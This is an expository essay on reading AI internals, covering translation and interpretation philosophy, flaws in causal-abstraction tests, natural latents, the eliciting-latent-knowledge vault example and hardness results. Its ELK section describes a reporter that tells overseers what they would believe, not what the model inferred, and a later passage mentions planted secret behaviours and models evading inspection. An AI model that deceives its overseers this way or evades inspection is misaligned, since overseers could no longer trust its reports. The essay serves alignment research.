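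This is good evidence against the idea that fitting data step by step cannot lead to new concepts, but it is less clear how far it applies to networks. One reader suggested that physics was easy because data was nearly unlimited and theories were easy to test. The reply was that networks offer even more of both, although what people want to know about them is more complicated and less suited to elegant mathematics. Another reader attributed the success of physics to being able to explain whole systems by their parts, whereas biologists understand single neurons well but not groups of them. This seems the most important difference, because measuring every artificial neuron exactly doesn't help much if the explanation lies in how thousands of them interact.

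### Meaning that depends on the rest of a mind

A mind that keeps learning, unlike the alien program, changes while people study it. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2023) asks what happens to people's understanding of such a mind as it moves beyond what humans know.

His argument starts from the claim that what an idea or skill does depends on the rest of the mind. Software works the same way. Suppose a program contains the line

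total = price + charge(price),

where "charge" calculates a 10 per cent tax. A price of 100 gives a total of 110, and a reader might note that the line adds the tax. If a programmer later rewrites "charge" so that it returns a 10 per cent discount as a negative number, the same line gives 90. Nobody has changed the line, but the note is now wrong. Similarly, an agent may behave very differently with the same goal if it changes its decision theory, the rule by which it chooses among actions.

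People usually get around this by using their own minds as a model, which Benson-Tilsen calls "gemini modelling". Someone can predict what a friend will do with a coffee cup by consulting their own idea of one, because the two people have similar ideas and similar surrounding knowledge. This works less well when the surrounding knowledge differs. When a mind acquires an idea that humans lack, that idea becomes part of the context for its older ideas, which then start to have consequences that humans don't expect. Those older ideas are part of the context for others in turn, so the strangeness compounds.

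He illustrates this with set theorists discussing "HOD mice" and the "proper forcing axiom". An outsider can tell that they are reasoning but can't check the reasoning, because it may depend on unstated premises. If the theorists invented a powerful new way of thinking and used it first in set theory, the outsider wouldn't notice and would be unprepared when they applied it to something else.

He uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea to explain why a reading can become outdated. A growing mind may replace an idea that people have understood, or keep the idea but replace something it depended on, as happened with "charge". A mind may also deal with the same subject through several separate structures. People who understand one of them may then believe they understand how the mind treats the subject, even though the other structures do much of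 the processing.

People don't always need to understand everything. Someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move can still predict that he will beat a weak player.

Several of these points apply to a frozen model, whose weights no longer change. The effect of a direction in its activations depends on the weights that come after it. During training, the network may also have built unfamiliar features on top of other unfamiliar features, compounding their strangeness. Several structures may do the same job, which could be why removing the French-detecting neuron hardly affected the larger language model in Gurnee's experiment.

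A correct label for a fixed set of weights does not expire, and researchers can study those weights for years. If the label fails on a new kind of input, it was too narrow from the beginning. Further training, however, can change both a feature and what depends on it, so researchers must recheck their readings afterwards. Even with fixed weights, a model can pick up new terms and methods from a long text or from notes it has written, so the same direction might play different roles in different contexts. Researchers can at least replay those contexts. Microscope AI would avoid most of the problem by studying a fixed network, but researchers would have to keep rereading a system that goes on learning.

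### Radical translation and radical interpretation

Philosophers had already asked how anyone could discover meanings without a dictionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment of "radical translation", in which a translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out the words for yes and no, she can test her guess by pointing at other things, asking "Gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker agrees.

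Whenever a rabbit is present, though, so are its attached parts and a momentary stage of its life. The speaker's answers therefore fit "rabbit", "attached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" equally well. Asking the speaker to count doesn't settle the matter, even though one rabbit has many parts, because the translator can always adjust her translations of the counting words to compensate. Quine allowed only observable behaviour as evidence. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the translator can't discover it.

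A researcher who labels a direction in a network is in a similar position, but can also use the network's internal workings as evidence. If two labels lead to the same predictions for every possible input and intervention, they are equally good readings. Quine's argument therefore does little to undermine reading in this sense, although it casts doubt on the idea that each structure has a single correct label. A more serious problem is that two labels can lead to the same predictions for every input researchers have tried but different predictions for others, though further experiments can distinguish between them.

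Donald Davidson, Quine's student, changed the task from translation to interpretation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, his interpreter tries to state when each sentence is true, for instance:

"Gavagai!" is true when x says it at time t if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. Suppose the speaker also says "Gavagai!" when a hare runs past. Perhaps the word means "rabbit" and he has made a mistake, or perhaps it means "rabbit or hare" and he is right. To make progress, the interpreter has to follow the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker reasons fairly consistently and that his beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true. In Davidson's view, someone whose behaviour showed too little consistency would have no thoughts to interpret. Lander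 University quotes a related maxim of Quine's, that if someone seems to say something startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference between languages.

Charity is useful for interpreting the sentiment neuron, whose activity only roughly matches human judgements of sentiment. An interpreter applying it would look for a different concept that the neuron tracks accurately before concluding that it tracks sentiment badly. But she has to write the condition after "if and only if" in her own words. If she has no concept for what the network responds to, she can only write down the nearest condition she knows, and charity may then make the network seem more familiar than it is. She also can't safely assume that a language model's activations mostly represent truths about the world, since training rewards the model for predicting people's errors too.

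### Alien content and alien metasemantics

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her the whole network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. She watches her own data pass through it, points at the number 13,483 in one neuron's output and asks what it means about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself. Lucie has complete data, but at a level that doesn't help her understand the decision.

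She also asks what makes 550 a credit score. With different training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. This is a question in metasemantics, the study of what makes words or other things mean what they do. Philosophers have proposed several answers for human language, including speakers' intentions, shared conventions and causal history. On the causal view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because people's use of the name traces back to him, even if they know little about him.

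In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents humans lack, and that what determines an AI system's contents could be quite different from what determines human ones. Either could be true without the other. To illustrate alien content, they imagine a system that analyses huge amounts of data to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name, or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so badly that people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

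Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that interpretation always produces some result, as a follower of Davidson might reply. People might recognise that a system was sorting things into categories but have no matching categories of their own. Davidson's method also depends on finding beliefs, desires or rational actions, and an AI system may have none of these.

Even without a translation, people may be able to relate an alien concept to a human one that is similar, overlaps with it, or plays a corresponding role. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, so on some theories the two have different kinds of content, yet a listener can usually treat one as the other. Finding a match of this kind for an AI system requires some idea of what role its contents play.

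The same idea limits how strange a metasemantics can be. Cappelen and Dever consider someone who says that a pet rock is reporting snow, because for rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. This is unconvincing because the position of the crystals plays none of the roles that meaning plays. They draw a comparison with recessions. In a society without money, a slump in barter might count as a recession, but a widespread need for haircuts would not, because a recession has to be some kind of slowdown in economic activity. To judge whether a proposed metasemantics is plausible, people can ask why those facts, and not others, would determine meaning, a question Cappelen and Dever call meta-metasemantics. If humans and an AI system have too little in common for people to answer it, they can move up another level, and Cappelen and Dever see no limit to how many levels they might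 need.

Interventions test the role a state plays inside a network, which is part of what these theories concern, but they don't show what the inputs refer to. For example, a network may have learned that column 7 of a table predicts column 12, but people can't learn anything about farming from this until they know that the columns record rainfall and crop yields. This supports Olah's view that understanding a model requires understanding its data.

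### Eklund on alien languages

In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund responds to both ideas. He objects to the endless series of levels. If facts at each level determine those at the level below, the explanation of why a word means something never ends, and many philosophers think such chains are impossible. He suggests a simpler picture, with one general theory of what determines meaning in any language and more specific theories for particular languages. He adds that philosophers didn't need AI to see that their theories relied too much on human history. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of a human that comes into existence by chance. If thought required an evolutionary history, Swampman would have no thoughts, which seems wrong.

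His objection removes the hierarchy of levels, but people who want to interpret a network would still need the general theory to work out which facts matter.

Eklund separates unfamiliar predicates from unfamiliar structure. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to things that are green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. A language full of such words would be hard to learn, but Eklund doesn't call it alien, because "grue" still functions as an ordinary predicate. He is more interested in languages whose sentences contain nothing like names or predicates, and in languages that describe the world without true or false sentences.

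A sentence that looks alien may have a familiar meaning. "Socrates Plato", for example, could belong to a language in which two names side by side mean that they refer to the same person. Conversely, an AI system's ordinary English might have an unfamiliar structure. Eklund considers this possibility because the philosopher Gabe Dupre has argued that deep learning systems use general learning methods and lack the inborn language structures that humans have according to Noam Chomsky's theory. Eklund thinks the suggestion faces many problems, since a system with general abilities could learn the structure English has. He finds less reason to expect human structure in a language that such a system developed for itself.

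Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument that they are not. This is a reasonable case for possibility, but it doesn't estimate how likely trained networks are to have alien contents. The predicates he sets aside still matter a great deal in practice, because a network that used thousands of concepts like "grue" would be very hard to read. Structural strangeness would cause a different problem. Each direction in a sparse autoencoder's list works like a predicate that applies to an input more or less strongly, so the method might break a different kind of structure into misleading pieces, as it did with Llama's representation of years.

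Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that real models do have alien contents. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, which MIRI now publishes in revised form, he writes that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He argues that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is thinking, partly because its matrices are opaque, but also because its contents would very likely not translate into understandable human thoughts even if people could see past the numbers.

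Yudkowsky offers little direct support for this, but the preceding item on his list suggests a possible reason. Words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a model trained on words has no access to the processes that produced them and has to develop its own. This makes unfamiliar methods likely. It is weaker evidence for unfamiliar concepts, because a model can develop its own methods for handling familiar concepts, as the circle of weekdays shows. Such examples don't refute Yudkowsky, because researchers find the concepts they already know how to look for.

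### New words for new concepts

If a machine has concepts that people lack, people could invent words for them, as Hewitt and colleagues suggest for the sentiment neuron. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this. Suppose a system flashes a red light whenever it detects a certain property, which people call "gloobish". One way is to define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the light flash". Anyone can do that, but it achieves little. Someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, but they would gain nothing they couldn't get by quoting the Greek.

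It would be better if "gloobish" simply meant the property, and the machine's use of the concept determined which property that was. Human words often work like this. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he meant elms when he said "elm", because other speakers could tell them apart. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can rely on machines in the same way. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, and AI systems may not have knowledge in the relevant sense. Human rules for borrowing meanings may not extend to an alien language either.

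Even if the borrowing works, the word's usefulness depends on what people can connect it to. Suppose Green coins "bumping" for what happened when Eve moved on from slot 6 to slot 0. Green can now count bumps, notice that they become more common as the table fills, and wonder whether they explain why the program sometimes moves everything to a larger table. Someone who heard the word but knew nothing about slots could repeat it but couldn't do any of this.

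Some words of this kind have succeeded in science. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909, when nobody knew what genes were made of. The word was useful immediately because biologists already had breeding experiments to apply it to.

Describing a network might require thousands of new words whose meanings depend on one another. Set theory has many difficult terms, but their definitions lead back to sets and membership, so a student can learn them in order. Nobody has written such definitions for a network's features, and there may be no convenient order for learning them. But people often understand a network's inputs and outputs, so they can start by describing a new feature in terms of what activates it and what it causes. Neologism learning, in which researchers teach a model new words for concepts, is a practical test of how much a single word can convey.

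## Mathematical results on whether a structure fixes its own meaning

A new word for a feature is useful only if people can tell what the feature represents. Researchers hope to work this out from the network's structure, so it matters how far a structure can determine its own meaning. Mathematicians have proved that it can in some cases and can't in others, and most of these results depend on how much freedom the reader has in matching parts of the structure to ideas.

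### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that physics reveals only the structure of the world, meaning how things are related but not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave people knowing almost nothing. A relation, in the mathematical sense, is a list of pairs, so someone can give four stones any four-member structure by listing the right pairs. Claiming that the stones have that structure under some relation therefore amounts only to claiming that there are four of them. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

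One fix is to accept only real relations, such as one state causing the next. This rules out the stones but still allows more than one reading. For example, if a machine passes through four states in a fixed cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1, each state can be read as a pair of binary digits.

| State | Read as a counter | Read as a shifter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 01 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |

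In the middle column, the machine adds one at each step and returns to 00 after 11. In the right-hand column, it moves the second digit into first place and writes the opposite of the old first digit in second place, so 01 becomes 11 and then 10. Both readings predict every step correctly, but they describe different programs.

An intervention may not settle which reading is correct either. Suppose an engineer changes the first digit of 00 to get 10. Under the counter reading, this puts the machine in state 3, and it then moves to state 4, or 11, as a counter should. Under the shifter reading, it puts the machine in state 4, and it then moves to state 1, or 00, as a shifter should. The two readings are equally good only as long as each can have its own definition of a digit. If each digit has its own switch inside the machine, the engineer can flip one switch and see which state results,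 and at most one of the readings will match.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interpretability researchers face this choice when they test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they take two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base but replace one of its intermediate values with the value it computes for the source. They make the corresponding replacement in the network and check whether the two outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

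An alignment map φ specifies which replacement in the network corresponds to the one in the algorithm. It rewrites the activations h in new coordinates, φ(h). Researchers swap some of these coordinates between the two inputs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. The map must be reversible, but the basic definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be simple.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits on φ, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

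- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a distinct trace, the map can in effect identify both inputs from the activations. If every output is reachable, the map can then send the swapped activations to a point that produces the output the algorithm would have given. The map is then acting as a lookup table, and the same construction would work equally well for a different algorithm.

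Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible enough map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task, so the method can succeed even where the fifth assumption fails.

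Encouragingly, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared when the map was fitted. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a known set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that it will work on new cases. A reading, as defined here, has to predict new cases, so a lookup table doesn't qualify.

### What simpler maps restore

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, often just rotations, on the theory that networks store features as directions. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In a language model with 410 million weights, they matched the name-order algorithm only as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map matched it from the start of training. A linear map can still miss a feature that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small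 recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, but that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that such a map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one working feature. A simplified version of their example uses addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so a pupil carries a one. Suppose a network has an activation c that is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't, but never uses it. Suppose also that any number s placed along another direction is added to the final answer, and that s is normally 0. A researcher now picks the linear coordinates

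u = c and v = s − 10c.

For 27 + 64, u = 1 and v = −10. The researcher replaces u with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, so u becomes 0. Converting back gives c = 0 and s = −10, and the network answers 81, just as the pupil's method would with the carry removed. Every other swap also matches the pupil's method, including swaps between two sums that both have a carry, which change nothing. The test therefore succeeds on every swap but still leads to a false conclusion, because the network ignores c.

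Sutter and colleagues found a feature of this sort, the carry in two-digit addition, in Llama-3.1-8B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. When they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy at this task fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on those dimensions, but not quite proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be perfectly aligned for a genuine feature, namely whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. Rotations failed to match the carry in this model, but a version of the theorem also covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

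Interventions still have value, but these results mean that researchers should fit a map on some cases, test it on different ones, and delete what they find to check that the network needs it. Even then, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented. Locating the variables requires assigning each one its own block, much as the engineer needed a separate switch for each digit.

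### Many explanations of one small network

Even a tiny network can have surprisingly many rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

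Starting from the network's parts, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

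These figures do not mean that there were more than 45,000 different algorithms, since Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit with an unnecessary neuron can also count separately from the same circuit without it. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. This gives some hope that the structure of large language models is more constrained, since they perform a huge number of tasks, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

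Whether it matters that a network has more than one explanation depends on what people want to use it for. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe motion in different terms and make the same predictions, so an engineer can use either. But if two explanations place a dangerous ability in different neurons, someone who wants to remove it would change different parts of the network depending on which explanation they used.

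Stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that if two models behave identically and their hidden factors are connected in the same pattern, the two versions of each factor differ only in scale and starting point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem assumes that the factors' effects are linear and that each factor has an "anchor", an observable quantity that depends on no other factor. If the anchor equals az + b in one model and a′z′ + b′ in the other, where z and z′ are the factor's values, then z′ = (az + b − b′)/a′. The structure then fixes everything except the units, provided that somebody knows what the anchor measures.

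### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The missing constraint may come from the world. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the environment favours certain high-level concepts, so many different minds learning about it will end up with roughly the same ones. If this is true, a network's concepts should often have human counterparts, even if the network stores them very differently.

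One argument for it comes from how children learn words. There are 1,024 possible pictures made of ten black or white pixels, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them into dogs and non-dogs. A child who considered every division possible would have to see all 1,024 pictures labelled. Real children learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have a short list of candidate meanings, and other people must have nearly the same list. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also cite the human-like concepts that researchers find in networks and signs that separately trained networks converge. But people have similar brains and bodies as well as a shared world, so the argument from children is weaker for machines.

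Wentworth and David Lorell made part of the hypothesis precise. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. A latent variable Λ is natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

**Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

**Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, learning about one part gives you no more information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and once you know the temperature, learning about the molecules in one portion gives you no information about those in the other.

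In practice redundancy is only approximate, so the condition becomes H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once X₁ is known, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

### A biased coin in two halves

Suppose someone flips a coin 2,000 times. The coin's probability of heads is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first flip. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 flips and X₂ the rest. If the first half contains 700 heads, the second half will probably contain about 700 too, so the halves carry information about each other.

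The bias explains all of this. Someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time gets no help from the first half of the flips in predicting the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because 1,000 flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03.

A cruder variable is easier to recover. Let M be the face that came up more often in the first half. The same face nearly always comes up more often in the second half, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second half is left with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, where the halves can easily disagree. But M doesn't mediate between the halves, because knowing that heads came up more often doesn't tell you whether the count was 510 to 490 or 900 to 100, so the first half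 still helps to predict the second. Rounding the bias gives a variable in between. Coarser rounding makes the variable easier to recover from one half but leaves more of the connection between the halves unexplained.

### When two modellers can translate

Suppose Alice and Bob each model X₁ and X₂, using latent variables Λ_A and Λ_B respectively. Their models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each latent variable mediates between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Λ_A is natural if and only if someone could work out its value from Bob's variable, whichever mediating variable he uses.

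To see why naturalness is enough, suppose Alice's variable Λ_A can be read from either part of the world, X₁ or X₂, but Bob's variable Λ_B leaves it uncertain. For example, suppose Λ_A is "heads" with probability 0.9 for some value of Λ_B. The two parts are independent given Λ_B, so readings from X₁ and X₂ would disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. But by redundancy they never disagree, so Λ_B can't leave any uncertainty about Λ_A, which means Λ_A is a function of Λ_B.

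For the other direction, Bob may choose X₁ as his latent variable, since once he knows X₁ he has nothing more to learn from it about X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other. The result also holds when the two conditions are met only approximately, with small errors. In the coin example, the general bound shows that the bias determines M to within about 0.12 bits.

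*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* reports two runs of one clustering program, from different starting points, on real measurements of about 150 iris flowers. Each run sorted the flowers into groups carrying 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's group in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its group in the other. This is an easy case because both runs used the same method and the same four measurements.

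The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but places no limit on how complicated it is, so the result is less reassuring about AI than it may seem. For example, Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable. If X₁ is a photograph, a list of its pixels counts as a latent variable from which one can recover Alice's concept, even though having the pixels is not the same as having the concept. A network might contain a human concept only in this sense, and people would still have to find the function that recovers it.

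### Where the conditions fail

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room, where the natural latent should be whatever is in the room. If X₁ and X₂ are copies of a single bit, that bit is an exact natural latent. But if one copy is wrong 1% of the time, no exact natural latent exists, because nobody can recover any shared variable from each copy with certainty. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, most distributions have no exact natural latent. They have a simplest variable that mediates and a largest variable that is redundant, with a gap between the two. Whether an approximate natural latent exists depends on the size of the gap.

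The theorem is also more robust to errors in mediation and redundancy than to disagreement about predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a million-bit channel. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure of the distance between predictions, they are only about 50 bits apart, because that much evidence would persuade either of them that the other is right. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty.

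Several readers thought concepts should behave this way, since a short report of a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole subject. That seems right, but it suggests only that the measure is a poor test of whether two minds see the world alike, and the guarantee still fails.

The assumption of equal predictions is the most serious limit on using the theorem to read unfamiliar content. In a discussion of *Natural Latents*, one reader concluded that an approximate translation should exist for any part of reality that a superintelligence does not model much better than people do, as long as the theorem tolerates approximate agreement. There is no such guarantee where the superintelligence predicts much better, which is where people have most to learn from it.

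Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth is willing to assume that different minds agree about what is near what in space and time, but a model trained only on text has no direct access to either. The two researchers also found a fatal flaw in a proof that would have extended the result to latent variables with some randomness, and withdrew it in an update to the post that introduced *Natural Latents*. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows that there may be no faithful mapping between a network's concepts and a person's, although its author doesn't expect this.

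Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many concepts. It attaches each latent variable to the set of observations it helps to explain. In an example from *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, 36 points fall into four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster and broader ones for the groups. If two models are both perfectly organised in this way, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the matching set in the other. Natural latents are a special case. Perfect organisation is again demanding, because every variable must be recoverable from any single observation it helps to explain.

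### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even when a translation exists, people have to find it, and the obvious way is to train a translator on examples. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, published a report on why this may fail. The report called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

The report imagines a vault that protects a diamond. One network, the predictor, learns to predict what the vault's camera will show. A second, the reporter, receives the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. They may instead get a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe.

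| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief took the diamond | empty stand | no | no |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | diamond | no | yes |

The first two rows don't distinguish between the reporters. The third does, but people who see only the camera would label it "yes". If such a case gets into the training data, training on it favors the wrong reporter, the human simulator. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the human simulator matches the labels perfectly whenever they are what people believe.

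The center looked for other ways to favour the direct translator, such as preferring simpler or faster reporters, but each ran into a counterexample. If the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could take more work than simulating a person, especially since a good predictor may already contain a model of how people think. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for the concepts in question, they should be close to human ones and easy to translate, but training would still have to find that translation.

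Some researchers make the point with an extreme case, a predictor that models everything as quantum fields and has no variable for people or diamonds. It might match a human overseer's answers by tracking the vibrations of the air in one part of the overseer's office. When the overseer leaves, the vibrations continue but no longer mean anything. A critic replied that a model which predicts text through quantum fields must constantly recover words and opinions from those fields, so it would have had plenty of practice at translation. This makes it likely that the model can translate, but it doesn't show that a reporter trained on human labels would use that ability rather than track the air in the office.

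### Concepts that outgrow the translator

In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different worry, using the example of an observer who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The observer decodes the visual system and finds an instinct for hunger but no concept of genetic fitness, and plans to correct this once the animals are clever enough to have one. Then humans appear, and most of their new abilities come from culture instead of changes in their genes. Soares expects AI to make a similar leap, with concepts that change so fast that a tool that translates them fails when people need it most.

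Christiano replied that the plan is to update the translator along with the model, not to have an outsider decode a finished mind. The task is to take a translator that is good before one small step of training and find one that is good after it. If the model also learns in other ways, for example by reasoning or by trial and error after its release, the translator has to account for those changes too. He asked for a concrete description of a kind of thinking that would defeat the plan, and said that existing proposals failed for much more basic reasons.

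Wentworth objected that finding a faithful concrete description may be the hardest part of the problem, so researchers who wait for one will work on the wrong things. Christiano answered that people normally discover a deep difficulty by studying specific failures, and that he knew of no failures that pointed to this difficulty. His demand is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it is weaker as evidence of safety, because a lack of known counterexamples is little evidence about a kind of mind that nobody has seen. The step-by-step plan also needs a good reporter to start from, and the center had not found a way to get one that worked in every case it could imagine.

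Its later work tries to avoid translation by studying heuristic arguments, which are explanations of a network's behaviour that may fall short of proof. For example, if two neurons are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, the first estimate would be that they are active together on 1 per cent, and this would be revised if there turned out to be a reason why they go together. Given a good explanation of why the predictor normally predicts that a diamond will be visible, a program could raise an alarm when the same prediction arises for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the camera. Nobody would have to find the predictor's concept of a diamond. But the alarm would not show what had happened, and harmless changes might also set it off.

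This approach assumes that an explanation exists. In 2025 the center conjectured, roughly, that if a network has a striking property that would almost never arise by chance, there is a short explanation for it that a computer can check efficiently. The conjecture is unproved. Even if it is true, people might not be able to understand the explanation.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with n connections has 2ⁿ possible sets of connections, too many to try them all. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many natural versions of this search problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a given behaviour, are at least NP-hard. This means no known method solves every case in time that grows moderately with the size of the network, and most experts believe none exists. Several versions stay hard even if an approximate answer will do.

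Less ambitious goals can be easy, such as finding a circuit that performs the task and has at least one essential component. Researchers can remove components one at a time until the behaviour disappears, which takes at most one test per component. The last component removed was essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. That circuit performs the task, but it may be far from the smallest and may contain a lot of irrelevant material.

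Cryptography supplies a stronger barrier: under standard assumptions, there are networks whose function no efficient reader can recover, even with access to every weight.

These results do not establish how hard it is to read an ordinary trained network. A hardness result means that any efficient method fails on some networks, but those may be networks that nobody would train. Training a neural network is itself NP-hard in the worst case, even for some networks with only three neurons, yet developers routinely train enormous ones. Researchers who read a network can also use its training data and earlier versions of its weights, which the theorems usually leave out. Ordinary training also does not specifically select for unreadable networks.

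But it doesn't specifically favour readable networks either, and successful training is no evidence that the result is easy to explain. The worst case also becomes more relevant if a developer has planted a secret behaviour or a model has learned to evade inspection.

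## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can test a reading method on a system that people already understand and compare the result with how the system actually works. A method that fails there is unlikely to do better on a system nobody understands. Success is harder to judge, because the people running the test usually know what they are looking for.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

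In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect, so a simulation could track every transistor. The simulated chip started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for three animal behaviours.

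Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adder consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce a description like this.

| Method | Result | What the chip does |
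|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | All the transistors are physically alike; the types partly reflect their roles in circuits |
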